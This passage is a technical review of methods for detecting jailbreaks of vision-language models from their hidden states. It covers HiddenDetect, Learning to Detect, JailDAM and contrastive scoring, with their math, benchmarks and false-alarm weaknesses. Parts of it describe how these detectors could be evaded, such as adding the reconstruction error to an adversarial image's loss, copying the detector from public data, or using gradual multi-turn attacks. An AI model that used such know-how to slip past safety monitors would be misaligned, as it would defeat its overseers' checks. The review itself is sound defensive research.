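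The image tests have no such control. Every harmless input comes from MM-Vet, which gives models tasks such as reading signs, solving equations and explaining jokes. None of these inputs resembles a FigStep image with a harmless list in it, such as the steps for repotting a plant. A detector could do well by reacting to the odd format of the attacks, or to their unpleasant subjects, without telling a harmful request from a harmless question on the same subject. HiddenDetect has no classifier that could learn the format, so this is less of a worry than for a trained detector, but the results can't rule it out.

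Jiang and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. AUROC can hide a high false-alarm rate, as the MirrorCheck result from Liang and colleagues showed, and HiddenDetect's users must choose the threshold themselves. MM-Vet is also too small to measure the rate precisely. It has 218 questions, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is about two questions, and the tests may have used fewer than 218 because Jiang and colleagues drew random samples to keep the harmful and harmless sets roughly equal in size. Other groups have since measured HiddenDetect on their own data, with different results.

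The published results also leave out adversarial images. The project's code repository lists one test set that pairs four adversarial images with harmful prompts, and another with 300 prompts from JailbreakV-28K, a large jailbreak benchmark. The paper has no results for either set, so its image results cover only typographic attacks and generated pictures.

### How much depends on the layers

To find out whether the choice of layers matters, Jiang and colleagues ran the detector with the chosen layers only, with all layers, and with the chosen layers left out. This time they used a plain sum instead of the trapezoid rule, and MM-Vet supplied the harmless inputs throughout:

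| Layers used | FigStep as text | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All but the chosen layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

(The first preprint labels these same numbers AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, and the published version labels them AUROC. Guessing gives about 0.5 on either measure when the two classes are equal in size.)

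On MM-SafetyBench, the choice of layers hardly matters as long as the sum includes the good ones. It matters much more on FigStep images, where the detector does no better than guessing without the chosen layers, and adding the other layers to the chosen ones lowers the result from 0.830 to 0.640. So on the harder attack, much of the performance depends on a range of layers selected using twelve examples, one of them a FigStep image. The paper doesn't report the obvious check, which is to repeat the selection with other sets of twelve and see how much the range and the results change.

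In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether these layers influence refusals. They scaled up the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA and counted how often the model refused harmless questions containing suspicious words. Every question came with the same unrelated picture, which the model was allowed to ignore. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 when the weights were 10% larger and to 49 when they were 20% larger. Scaling only half of the range had a smaller effect. This suggests that the layers take part in refusals, but the researchers did not try scaling layers outside the range, which might also have raised refusals.

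### A sentence that contradicts the method

HiddenDetect only works if harmful inputs score higher on the refusal words than harmless ones. Section 5.4 of the paper plots FigStep attacks and harmless MM-Vet questions along the refusal direction on LLaVA. According to the text, the attacks have moved towards refusal by layer 10, and the two groups are furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. But the text also describes those layers as ones where "benign queries exhibit stronger refusal projections", which is the reverse of what the method needs.

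If that were true, the detector would rank these inputs backwards in the layers that separate them best, and an AUROC of 0.846 on FigStep images would be very hard to explain. Jiang and colleagues most likely wrote "benign" where they meant "malicious", and the error remained in the published version. They add that in the final layer many malicious queries still score lower than benign ones. This fits the rest of the paper, which uses earlier layers because the signal in the final layer is weak.

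## Learning to Detect, which trains without any attack examples

HiddenDetect needs a list of refusal words, and its designers chose the layers using a few examples that included jailbreaks. Learning to Detect, a method from Liang and colleagues, needs neither the list nor those examples, and uses jailbreaks only for testing. It learns to recognise plainly harmful requests at each layer, then learns how harmless inputs normally score on that measure and flags any input that departs from the pattern.

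The detector separates attacks from simple questions about images almost perfectly, but it does worse when the harmless questions are harder. The October 2025 paper mostly uses simple questions. Its revised version, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses harder ones throughout.

### An unsafe probability for each layer

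Training starts with 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from GQA, a large set of questions that test reasoning about pictures. Liang and colleagues use the image generator PixArt-Sigma to make a picture for every request. The harmful inputs state the request openly in the text and show a matching scene.

At each layer, a linear classifier converts the last-token state $h_l$ into a probability that the input is unsafe:

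$$C_l(h_l) = \sigma(w_l \cdot h_l + b_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w_l$ and the offset $b_l$ are what the classifier learns. Training adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \left[\, y \log C_l(h_l) + (1-y)\log(1 - C_l(h_l)) \,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe input and 0 for a safe one, and $N$ is the number of inputs. The loss is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. If a state is (1, 2), the weights are (0.5, 1) and the offset is −1.5, the sum is 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1, and the unsafe probability is 0.73.

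A real state might have 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 200 examples, and its accuracy on the training inputs means very little. Liang and colleagues check each classifier on another 100 pairs and keep only the layers where it gets at least 90% right. The probabilities from those layers, in order, form a short vector $S$, with one number per layer instead of thousands. The exact cut-off hardly matters, since moving it anywhere between 80% and 97% changed the average AUROC by less than 0.02 on every model.

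### Scoring an input by how badly it reconstructs

The second stage is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Liang and colleagues train it on the vectors of 320 harmless inputs and keep 80 more for validation. Because it only ever practises on harmless vectors, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

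$$\hat{S} = f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(S)), \qquad \delta = \lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert^2$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ does the compressing and $f_{\text{dec}}$ the rebuilding. The formula adds up the squared gaps over all layers, but the reported errors never exceed 1, so the researchers probably divide by the number of layers. The toy example below does the same, with three layers and invented reconstructions:

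| Input | Unsafe probabilities | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a photo | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.0005 |
| Request to turn a chart into code | 0.35, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.104 |
| Jailbreak | 0.40, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.167 |

For the jailbreak, the gaps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and their squares average 0.167. This is above the threshold of 0.075, so the detector flags the jailbreak even though no layer classifies it with high confidence. The detector also flags the harmless request for code, because such middling probabilities were rare in the autoencoder's training data.

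The first stage is clearly necessary. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw hidden states instead of probabilities, the average AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483 in the October tests, which is worse than guessing. An unusual hidden state is therefore weak evidence of an attack by itself, presumably because most variation between inputs has nothing to do with safety.

It's harder to tell how much the autoencoder adds. Learning to Detect replaced it with a rule that flags an input if any layer's probability exceeds a limit taken from harmless inputs, and the average AUROC fell to between 0.710 and 0.879. But one noisy layer is enough to trigger that rule, and the ablations don't include the obvious alternative of averaging the probabilities.

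The whole check took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, less than any other method in the same tests. For a new model, the classifiers took 12 seconds to train and the autoencoder took 2.

### A signal by layer 4

At most layers, jailbreaks get a higher average unsafe probability than the harmless training inputs and a lower one than the openly harmful training requests. The attacks therefore weaken the signal without removing it, which fits the view of Wei and colleagues that harmfulness can remain detectable in the activations when the model fails to refuse.

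These are averages, and individual attacks and harmless inputs overlap a lot. For each layer, Liang and colleagues measured the range between the lowest value for an attack and the highest value for a harmless input. This overlap averaged 41% to 44%, depending on the model. A single odd input can widen it because the measure uses extremes, but it suggests that no single layer would make a good detector.

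The classifiers passed 90% accuracy as early as layer 4. Liang and colleagues say that text-only language models typically need about ten layers, and suggest that pictures help safety concepts emerge sooner. This seems to conflict with HiddenDetect, where Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaks later for jailbreaks with pictures.

Both findings could be right because the two methods measure different things. A linear classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups, including one that has no influence on the answer. HiddenDetect's score rises only when the hidden state moves towards words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which probably happens in later layers. A model might represent the harmful subject at layer 4 and only start moving towards a refusal at layer 20. The inputs also differ. Liang and colleagues trained on undisguised requests, while the peaks at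 the latest layers in the HiddenDetect study came from disguised ones.

At layer 4, a classifier might also separate GQA from AdvBench partly by sentence form, since GQA consists of questions about a picture and AdvBench consists mostly of commands. Comparing the same 200 requests with and without their pictures would show whether the pictures lead to earlier recognition of harm. Without that comparison, the evidence that they do is weak.

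### How the ranking depends on the harmless questions

The October tests used 400 harmless inputs and five attacks on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM. With harmless inputs from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, the average AUROC was about 0.9999 on each model. The lowest result was 0.9997, for JOOD on LLaVA, and the results for MML, HADES, VAJM and UMK all rounded to 1.0000.

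Liang and colleagues then replaced SEED-Bench with 400 inputs from MM-Vet2, the successor to MM-Vet, whose tasks combine several skills:

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.891 |
| JOOD | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.966 |
| HADES | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| UMK | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.968 |

These results are still very good, and the averages are higher than those of any rival, although GradSafe ranked MML attacks better on all three models. The difference comes from the harmless inputs, whose average reconstruction error on LLaVA was 0.010 for SEED-Bench and 0.107 for MM-Vet2. The five attacks averaged between 0.48 and 0.90. SEED-Bench questions are probably much like the GQA questions that the detector trained on. The near-perfect figures therefore depend heavily on which harmless test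 set is used.

Sample size doesn't seem to be the problem. The revised paper includes a larger test with all 517 MM-Vet2 inputs and, for MML, more than 2,300 attacks. It also adds FC-Attack, which puts the request in a flowchart. The average AUROCs were 0.983, 0.984 and 0.970.

### One threshold on three sets of questions

Liang and colleagues used MOAT to set the threshold for LLaVA at 0.075, which gives about 10% false alarms there. The published numbers are enough to calculate, or at least estimate, the false-alarm rate on other harmless inputs.

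On SEED-Bench, the F1 at this threshold was 0.988 for every attack. The lowest error for any attack on LLaVA was 0.078, just above the threshold, so the detector caught all 400 attacks of each type. With no misses, false alarms (FP) are the only thing that can lower F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 400}{2 \times 400 + \text{FP}} = 0.988 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{FP} = \frac{800}{0.988} - 800 \approx 9.7$$

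The calculated 9.7 false alarms must be ten in reality, since F1 is rounded, so the false-alarm rate is 10 out of 400, or 2.5%. The same calculation gives about 3% for Qwen2.5-VL and 1% for CogVLM. These rates are below the intended 10% because MOAT questions are harder for the detector, with an average error of 0.024 on LLaVA compared with 0.010 for SEED-Bench.

On MM-Vet2, however, the average error for harmless inputs exceeds the threshold on all three models. On LLaVA, it is 0.107, against a threshold of 0.075. Most inputs may still fall below the threshold, because a few very large errors can raise an average. In the revised paper, the 90th percentile of about 100 held-out MM-Vet2 inputs is 0.253, so at least roughly 10% of them score above 0.075.

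The MM-Vet2 errors have a mean of 0.107 and a standard deviation of 0.138. If they follow a gamma distribution, a common shape for positive quantities with a long upper tail, roughly 43% of them exceed 0.075. A threshold that flags one SEED-Bench question in forty would then flag around two in five from MM-Vet2. This estimate is probably not far off, because the same distribution puts 12% of the errors above 0.253, close to the 10% in the held-out data.

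The MOAT threshold generalises to new attacks, catching all of them on LLaVA, but not to new kinds of harmless question. Liang and colleagues claim in the October paper that it generalises well, but they report F1 only on SEED-Bench.

The revised thresholds are three to five times higher. With them, average F1 is 0.949 on LLaVA, 0.947 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.921 on CogVLM, but they come from MM-Vet2, which also supplies the harmless test inputs. Someone running a product would need a sample of harmless requests from their own users to set the threshold this way.

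Liang and colleagues also tested harmless exam-style questions from the MMMU benchmark. On LLaVA, the average error was 0.029 for art, 0.102 for computer science and 0.113 for mathematics. These averages are well below the revised threshold of 0.253, but the average computer science or mathematics question would have raised an alarm at the old threshold. They report only means and standard deviations, not false-alarm rates.

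### Detection with few false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most products. At 1%, the detector caught at least 99.8% of every attack on every model when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench. These are the percentages that the revised paper gives for MM-Vet2:

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 47.7 | 99.9 | 70.5 |
| JOOD | 44.3 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
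| HADES | 98.0 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| MML | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAJM | 79.7 | 99.5 | 93.8 |
| UMK | 22.3 | 79.0 | 89.5 |
| Average | 48.7 | 76.4 | 71.7 |

On LLaVA, Learning to Detect has an average AUROC of 0.982 but misses about half of the attacks. The gap is clearest for UMK, where the AUROC is 0.976 but the detection rate is 22%.

The zero detection rates for MML are partly due to where the threshold falls. On LLaVA, the errors for MML attacks all lie between 0.443 and 0.536. The AUROC of 0.9645 means that a random harmless input scores above a random MML attack about 3.6% of the time, or about 14 inputs out of 400. A 1% false-alarm rate allows only four, so the threshold has to be above most of those 14, which also puts it above every MML attack. At a false-alarm rate of around 4 or 5%, the detector would probably catch nearly all of them. That rate would need to be about 7% on Qwen2.5-VL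 and 12% on CogVLM, where MML is a real weakness.

One of the harmless inputs that outscored an MML attack is a request to write Python code that reproduces a figure. Liang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are unusual enough to get a high error, while MML's puzzle lowers the unsafe probabilities.

Learning to Detect also tests an autoencoder trained to reconstruct openly harmful inputs badly. This training raised the AUROC for MML on all three models, for example from 0.880 to 0.991 on CogVLM, but lowered it for JOOD on all three, for example from 0.989 to 0.900 on Qwen2.5-VL. The average rose slightly on two models and fell on the third, so there was no clear gain overall.

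### Whether the data make the task easier

Liang and colleagues generated pictures for both the harmful and the harmless requests. If only the harmful requests had come with generated pictures, a classifier could have learned to recognise the output of an image generator. The low errors on SEED-Bench also suggest that the detector doesn't flag ordinary photographs just because it trained on synthetic ones.

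The wording of the requests is a bigger concern, for the same reason as with the layer 4 result. Learning to Detect tested part of this by replacing AdvBench with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Average AUROC stayed the same or improved slightly, reaching 0.984 to 0.985 on the three models, so the detector doesn't depend on anything specific to AdvBench. But HarmBench requests are also mostly commands, and the harmless examples still came from GQA. Replacing GQA with harmless commands would be more informative and might also reduce the false alarms on requests for code.

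All of the attacks except HADES start from the same MM-SafetyBench requests, so the tests mostly repeat one set of harmful aims in different disguises. This is a sensible way to compare disguises, but it provides little evidence about other harmful aims.

A more serious gap, as in HiddenDetect's image tests, is that none of the harmless requests use the same format as the attacks. The MML errors suggest that the format matters a great deal. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 kinds of harm, yet the MML errors on LLaVA have a standard deviation of only 0.014, compared with 0.238 for JOOD. If the score depended mainly on what the attacker wanted, it should vary more. The detector may be responding to MML's long, fixed instructions. If so, a request for a harmless recipe in the same puzzle format would score about as high as a request for a weapon.

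For some products this wouldn't matter, because few honest users send mirrored puzzles. It matters more for flowcharts, which people upload for ordinary reasons.

### Attacks on the detector itself

None of the attacks in these tests is designed to fool the detector. VAJM and UMK optimise an input to get an answer from the model, with no penalty for a high reconstruction error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully anticipate attacks that manipulate the internal representations, and leave such attacks to future work.

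Someone with the model's weights could easily set up such an attack. The linear classifiers and the autoencoder both have gradients, so the attacker could add the reconstruction error to the loss minimised when optimising the image. It is less clear whether this would work, because the image would have to keep the unsafe probabilities low at many layers while still getting a harmful answer. A similar trade-off hampered the patch attack that Wei and colleagues tried against their own defence.

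Keeping the detector's parameters secret might not help much. The training requests come from public datasets and fitting takes about 14 seconds, so an attacker who has the same open model could build a close copy and test attacks on it.

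## Representational Contrastive Scoring, which compares distances to benign and malicious examples

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) keeps examples of both attacks and harmless inputs, and scores a new input by which group its hidden state is closer to. The autoencoder in Learning to Detect is trained only on harmless inputs, so it tends to flag harmless questions of an unfamiliar kind. RCS is meant to avoid these false alarms. Hua and colleagues describe it in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

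In the paper's main test, on three models, RCS caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 10% to 25% of harmless inputs. The paper gives no separate figures for attacks with images and attacks in plain text, so the results are limited evidence of how well RCS detects image-borne jailbreaks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Hua and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a one-class detector called JailDAM. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, designed it for models whose hidden states are out of reach, so it uses vectors from CLIP instead. GPT-4o first turns a content policy into a list of unsafe concepts, 40 for each category of harm, and CLIP converts them into vectors. JailDAM then measures how closely an input's text and image match each concept:

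$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{E(S) \cdot P^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $E(S)$ is CLIP's vector for the text or the image, $P$ holds the concept vectors, and $d$ is the number of entries in a vector. The softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, which go to an autoencoder that works like the one in Learning to Detect. JailDAM also replaces its least-used concepts with features of new inputs as it runs, which raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 in tests by Nian and colleagues.

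All the harmless inputs in those tests came from MM-Vet. With MM-SafetyBench as the attack, Nian and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.947, and Hua and colleagues got 0.913 when they repeated the test. Hua and colleagues then kept the same trained detector and added new harmless inputs, which were questions about medical images from VQA-RAD and plain-text instructions from Alpaca.

| Harmless test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Detection rate |
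|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text instructions | 0.706 | 56.9% | 94.5% |

Precision would have fallen anyway, because the second test has more harmless inputs that the detector could wrongly flag. AUROC doesn't depend on the number of harmless inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the detector did worse. The medical questions caused the drop. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for MM-Vet and 0.158 for the attacks, so a typical question about a scan looked slightly more suspicious than a typical attack. The text instructions had lower errors.

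Adding medical questions to the training data would presumably fix this case. But a one-class detector needs examples of every kind of harmless input its users might send, and nobody has a complete list.

### Choosing a layer

RCS starts by looking for the layers where safe and unsafe inputs are furthest apart. Hua and colleagues do this with 100 pairs of nearly identical safe and unsafe prompts, all of them text, and compute three measures at each layer:

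$$\gamma = \frac{2}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}} \rVert}{\text{average distance within a group}}$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the width of the gap that a flat boundary with weights $w$ can leave between the two groups. The silhouette $s$ compares an input's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and negative when an input is closer on average to the other group. The discriminative ratio $R$ divides the distance between the two group averages by the typical distance between members of the same group.

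The three measures have different scales, so the method rescales each one across the layers to between 0 and 1 and averages them. The best layers were 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all layers, the combined score had a correlation above 0.8 with the finished detectors' performance. The search takes under five minutes on one GPU.

### From 4,096 numbers to 256

A small neural network then compresses the last-token state from thousands of numbers to 256. Writing $z$ for the compressed state, training minimises the sum of two losses:

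$$L_{\text{dataset}} = \sum_{\text{same dataset}} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert + \sum_{\text{different datasets}} \max(0,\, m_d - \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert)$$

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\, m_s - \lVert \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}} \rVert)$$

The first loss pulls inputs from the same dataset together and separates inputs from different datasets until they are at least $m_d$ apart. The second loss, which has five times the weight, separates the average of the harmless inputs from the average of the malicious ones until they are at least $m_s$ apart.

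The first loss trains the network to recognise which dataset an input came from, which is a slightly odd objective for a safety detector. Every training dataset is either entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so identifying the dataset is enough to classify a training input correctly. Hua and colleagues say the loss preserves the natural variety of harmless inputs. That may be true, but it could also encourage the network to rely on format and style.

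On layer 16 of LLaVA, compression improves the final decision more than the ranking. With raw states, the nearest-neighbour version of RCS had an AUROC of 0.961 and an accuracy of 85.3%. Compression raised these to 0.977 and 92.0%. Training the network requires both losses. Without the first, AUROC fell to 0.892 in a separate experiment, and without the second it fell to 0.880. Both are lower than the result without compression, so compressing with a badly trained network can be worse than using raw states.

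### The two distances

RCS comes in two versions that differ in how they measure distance. The first, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD), treats each training dataset as a cloud of points with a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance counts a step in a direction of wide spread as shorter than the same step in a direction of narrow spread:

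$$D_M(z, \mu, \Sigma) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}$$

The score is the distance to the nearest benign cloud minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

$$s_{\text{MCD}} = \min_{\text{benign}} D_M - \min_{\text{malicious}} D_M$$

Suppose the compressed state has only two numbers, and there is one cloud of each kind. The benign cloud is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. The malicious cloud is centred at (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. An attack at (5, 1) is √(5²/2² + 1²) = 2.7 from the benign cloud and √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 from the malicious one, so it scores 1.3. Three other inputs are included for comparison:

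| Input | Position | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a photo | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Question about a medical scan | (0, 5) | 5.0 | 7.8 | −2.8 |
| Familiar attack | (5, 1) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| New kind of attack | (0, 8) | 8.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

With a threshold of 0, MCD flags the familiar attack and lets the scan through. A one-class detector that uses only the distance to the benign cloud can't do both, because the scan is further from that cloud than the attack is. However, MCD misses the new attack in the last row, which a one-class detector would catch. That attack is far from both the benign and the malicious examples, but slightly closer to the benign ones.

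The second version, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales every compressed state to length 1 and compares the distances to the $k$-th nearest benign and malicious examples:

$$s_{\text{KCD}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{benign}} \rVert - \lVert z - z_{(k)}^{\text{malicious}} \rVert$$

For an input at (0.6, 0.8), with the relevant benign neighbour at (0, 1) and the malicious one at (0.8, 0.6), the distances are 0.63 and 0.28, and the score is 0.35. Hua and colleagues set $k$ to 50 so that a few odd examples can't decide the result, and larger values made little difference.

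They justify both scores with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma shows that, for any given false-alarm rate, the test with the highest detection rate uses the ratio of the input's probability under the malicious distribution to its probability under the benign one. A one-class detector estimates only the benign probability. This is a good reason to use attack examples, but it doesn't make RCS optimal. The KCD score subtracts distances, while the probability ratio depends on dividing them, and the two can rank inputs differently. Distances of 0.2 and 0.1 give a smaller difference than distances of 1.00 and 0.85, but a larger ratio. The lemma also requires the true distribution of attacks, which nobody knows for future attacks.

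KCD and MCD add little computation. On LLaVA, processing an input took 0.638 seconds. KCD added 0.026 seconds (about 4%) and MCD added 0.036 seconds (about 5.5%), mostly from running the compression network.

### A test that an outside encoder nearly passes

Before testing RCS, Hua and colleagues checked how difficult the usual test is. They followed JailDAM's procedure and fitted a plain Mahalanobis distance to 414 harmless MM-Vet2 questions, with no attack examples and no compression. They then compared the remaining fifth of MM-Vet2, about 100 questions, with three sets of attacks. They did this once with LLaVA's hidden states from layer 16 and once with vectors from FLAVA, a separate encoder for images and text that Singh and colleagues published in 2022. LLaVA does not use FLAVA, so FLAVA's vectors contain no information about whether LLaVA is about to refuse.

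These are the AUROCs, with JailDAM's for comparison:

| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, LLaVA | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Mahalanobis distance, FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Nearest neighbours, LLaVA | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| Nearest neighbours, FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |

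A textbook formula applied to an unrelated encoder beats a purpose-built detector here, probably because the harmless inputs and the attacks come from datasets that look different. HiddenDetect's image tests have the same weakness. A plot of LLaVA's hidden states shows the harmless inputs and the attacks as clearly separate clusters.

So a near-perfect AUROC on this kind of test is weak evidence that a detector recognises harm. This probably applies to Learning to Detect's results with SEED-Bench too.

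### What the harder test contains

For the main test, Hua and colleagues mixed text and images in both classes and used different datasets for training and testing. The numbers of inputs are as follows:

| | Harmless | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training, text | 500 Alpaca, 282 OpenAssistant | 300 AdvBench, 150 role-play jailbreaks |
| Training, images | 218 MM-Vet | 550 JailbreakV-28K |
| Test, text | 250 XSTest, 300 questions in FigStep's style | 200 XSTest, 350 FigStep requests as text |
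| Test, images | 450 VizWiz | 200 adversarial images, 150 FigStep images |

VizWiz consists of photos that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. The adversarial images are of the type Qi and colleagues introduced. The FigStep images also come from JailbreakV-28K, but the training data exclude FigStep attacks.

FLAVA does badly on this test. Hua and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.598 and 0.617 for its two best classifiers, which use clustering and logistic regression respectively. The clustering version caught 97.4% of attacks but flagged 72.9% of harmless inputs. The drop from 0.977 to about 0.60 is large enough to matter, even though the classifiers differ as well as the data.

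The text inputs probably explain much of the fall, because many of the harmless ones closely resemble the attacks. A detector can no longer classify them just by recognising which dataset they came from. It can still do this with the images, since every VizWiz photo is harmless and every FigStep or adversarial image is an attack. The harder test is therefore much better than the easy one for text, but has the same weakness for image-borne jailbreaks.

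Reading the protected model's own states seems to help a detector but isn't essential, although Hua and colleagues conclude from FLAVA's failure that it is. They also built a contrastive version of JailDAM that relies on CLIP, which, like FLAVA, is an outside encoder here. It has one autoencoder for harmless inputs and another for attacks, and its score is the difference between their errors. This version had an AUROC of 0.915, while RCS reached AUROCs up to 0.986 on LLaVA's hidden states.

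The contrastive version of JailDAM is also the clearest test of the contrastive idea, because the encoder stays the same. The original JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.789 on this data, though the version tested may be a simplified copy, since the appendix describes its input as plain CLIP vectors and doesn't mention the concept memory. Adding the second autoencoder raised the detection rate from 70.6% to 93.4% but lowered the false-alarm rate only from 27.1% to 24.4%. Attack examples clearly improved the detector, but at these thresholds they mostly helped it catch attacks, and the original complaint was about false alarms.

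The main test also contains no medical images. Hua and colleagues show that a one-class detector fails on medical images, but they don't report whether RCS does any better.

### Twenty runs on held-out attacks

Training the compression network starts from random weights, so Hua and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and reported averages and standard deviations. The table gives one of the three chosen layers for each model, with the rates in per cent:

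| Model and layer | Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, 16 | KCD | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 10.1 ± 6.1 | 0.977 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, 16 | MCD | 97.2 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 5.2 | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 22 | KCD | 96.3 ± 1.7 | 18.7 ± 5.2 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 22 | MCD | 98.2 ± 0.8 | 24.2 ± 4.9 | 0.981 |
| InternVL3-8B, 21 | KCD | 97.5 ± 1.4 | 15.5 ± 4.1 | 0.926 |
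| InternVL3-8B, 21 | MCD | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 17.0 ± 2.7 | 0.962 |

These AUROCs are higher than those of the other methods in the same test, including HiddenDetect, but the false-alarm rates are a problem. Layer 16 of LLaVA had the lowest rate, at 10.1%. The other two LLaVA layers had rates of 16.5% to 20.3%, and the three Qwen layers had rates of 17.8% to 25.2%. Even at 10.1%, if one request in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 107 false alarms for each attack it caught.

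KCD's false-alarm rate on layer 16 varies widely between runs. The lowest was 1.7%, but with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, another run could easily give 16%. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to the size of the network, which has around a million parameters but only 2,000 training examples, and expect more data to reduce it.

That is plausible, but the threshold seems to be a separate problem. For MCD on the same layer, AUROC varied by only 0.001 between runs, while the false-alarm rate varied by 5.2 points. MCD therefore ranked the inputs almost equally well in every run, but the threshold fell at a different place among the scores. The threshold comes from held-out examples of the training datasets, while the harmless test inputs come from other datasets. Learning to Detect had the same problem when a threshold set on MOAT was applied to questions from MM-Vet2.

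Setting a stricter threshold on the original data doesn't solve this. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reran KCD on Phi-3.5 with a threshold chosen to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data. In the test, KCD still flagged an average of 9% of the harmless image inputs, although its F1 was 0.97.

An AUROC close to 0.99 doesn't show that an operator could set RCS's threshold for less than 1% false alarms and still catch most attacks, although Hua and colleagues argue that it does. Learning to Detect's results on MML attacks showed that even at an AUROC of 0.986, a few harmless inputs with high scores can use up the allowed false alarms and push the threshold above most attacks. Hua and colleagues report no detection rate at 1% false alarms, so we don't know how many attacks RCS would catch at that rate.

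### How well it catches image attacks

Of the 900 attacks listed for the test, 550 are text and 350 have images. Hua and colleagues report only the combined rates, but these put a limit on how badly the detector can have done on images. (The published F1 scores for layer 16 fit equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, so the list may leave out 100 attacks. The estimates below assume 1,000 attacks, which makes them slightly more pessimistic.)

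On layer 16 of LLaVA, MCD missed 2.8% of attacks, or about 28, and KCD missed about 59. Even if every miss were an image attack, MCD would have caught 92% of the 350 image attacks and KCD 83%. If every miss were a FigStep image, MCD would have caught 81% of the FigStep images and KCD 61%. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the misses were surely text attacks.

The range of possible false-alarm rates on harmless images is too wide to be useful. KCD flagged about 101 of the 1,000 harmless inputs. Its rate on harmless images could be anywhere from zero, if none of the flagged inputs were VizWiz photos, to 22%, if all of them were. For MCD, the upper limit is 34%.

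People upload poor photographs, like those in VizWiz, and these can confuse a detector. JailGuard failed on a harmless request to read a blurry CAPTCHA because Qwen read different characters each time. This doesn't show that RCS fails on the same photos, since RCS doesn't compare answers.

The "held-out" image attacks were also not entirely new. The training data contain no FigStep or adversarial images, so this is a fairer test of new attacks than HiddenDetect had. But they do include "query-related" attacks from JailbreakV-28K, and Hua and colleagues place MM-SafetyBench in the same family. Some MM-SafetyBench pictures show words, so the training images may have included text even though they didn't include FigStep.

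### An attack with no close relatives

SafeMTData contains real examples similar to the new attack in the two-number example. Its conversations start with innocent questions and become more harmful over several turns. When Hua and colleagues tested RCS on 100 of them, with no such conversations in the training data, accuracy was 11.2%. The individual requests look harmless, so their hidden states are presumably closer to the benign examples than to the known attacks.

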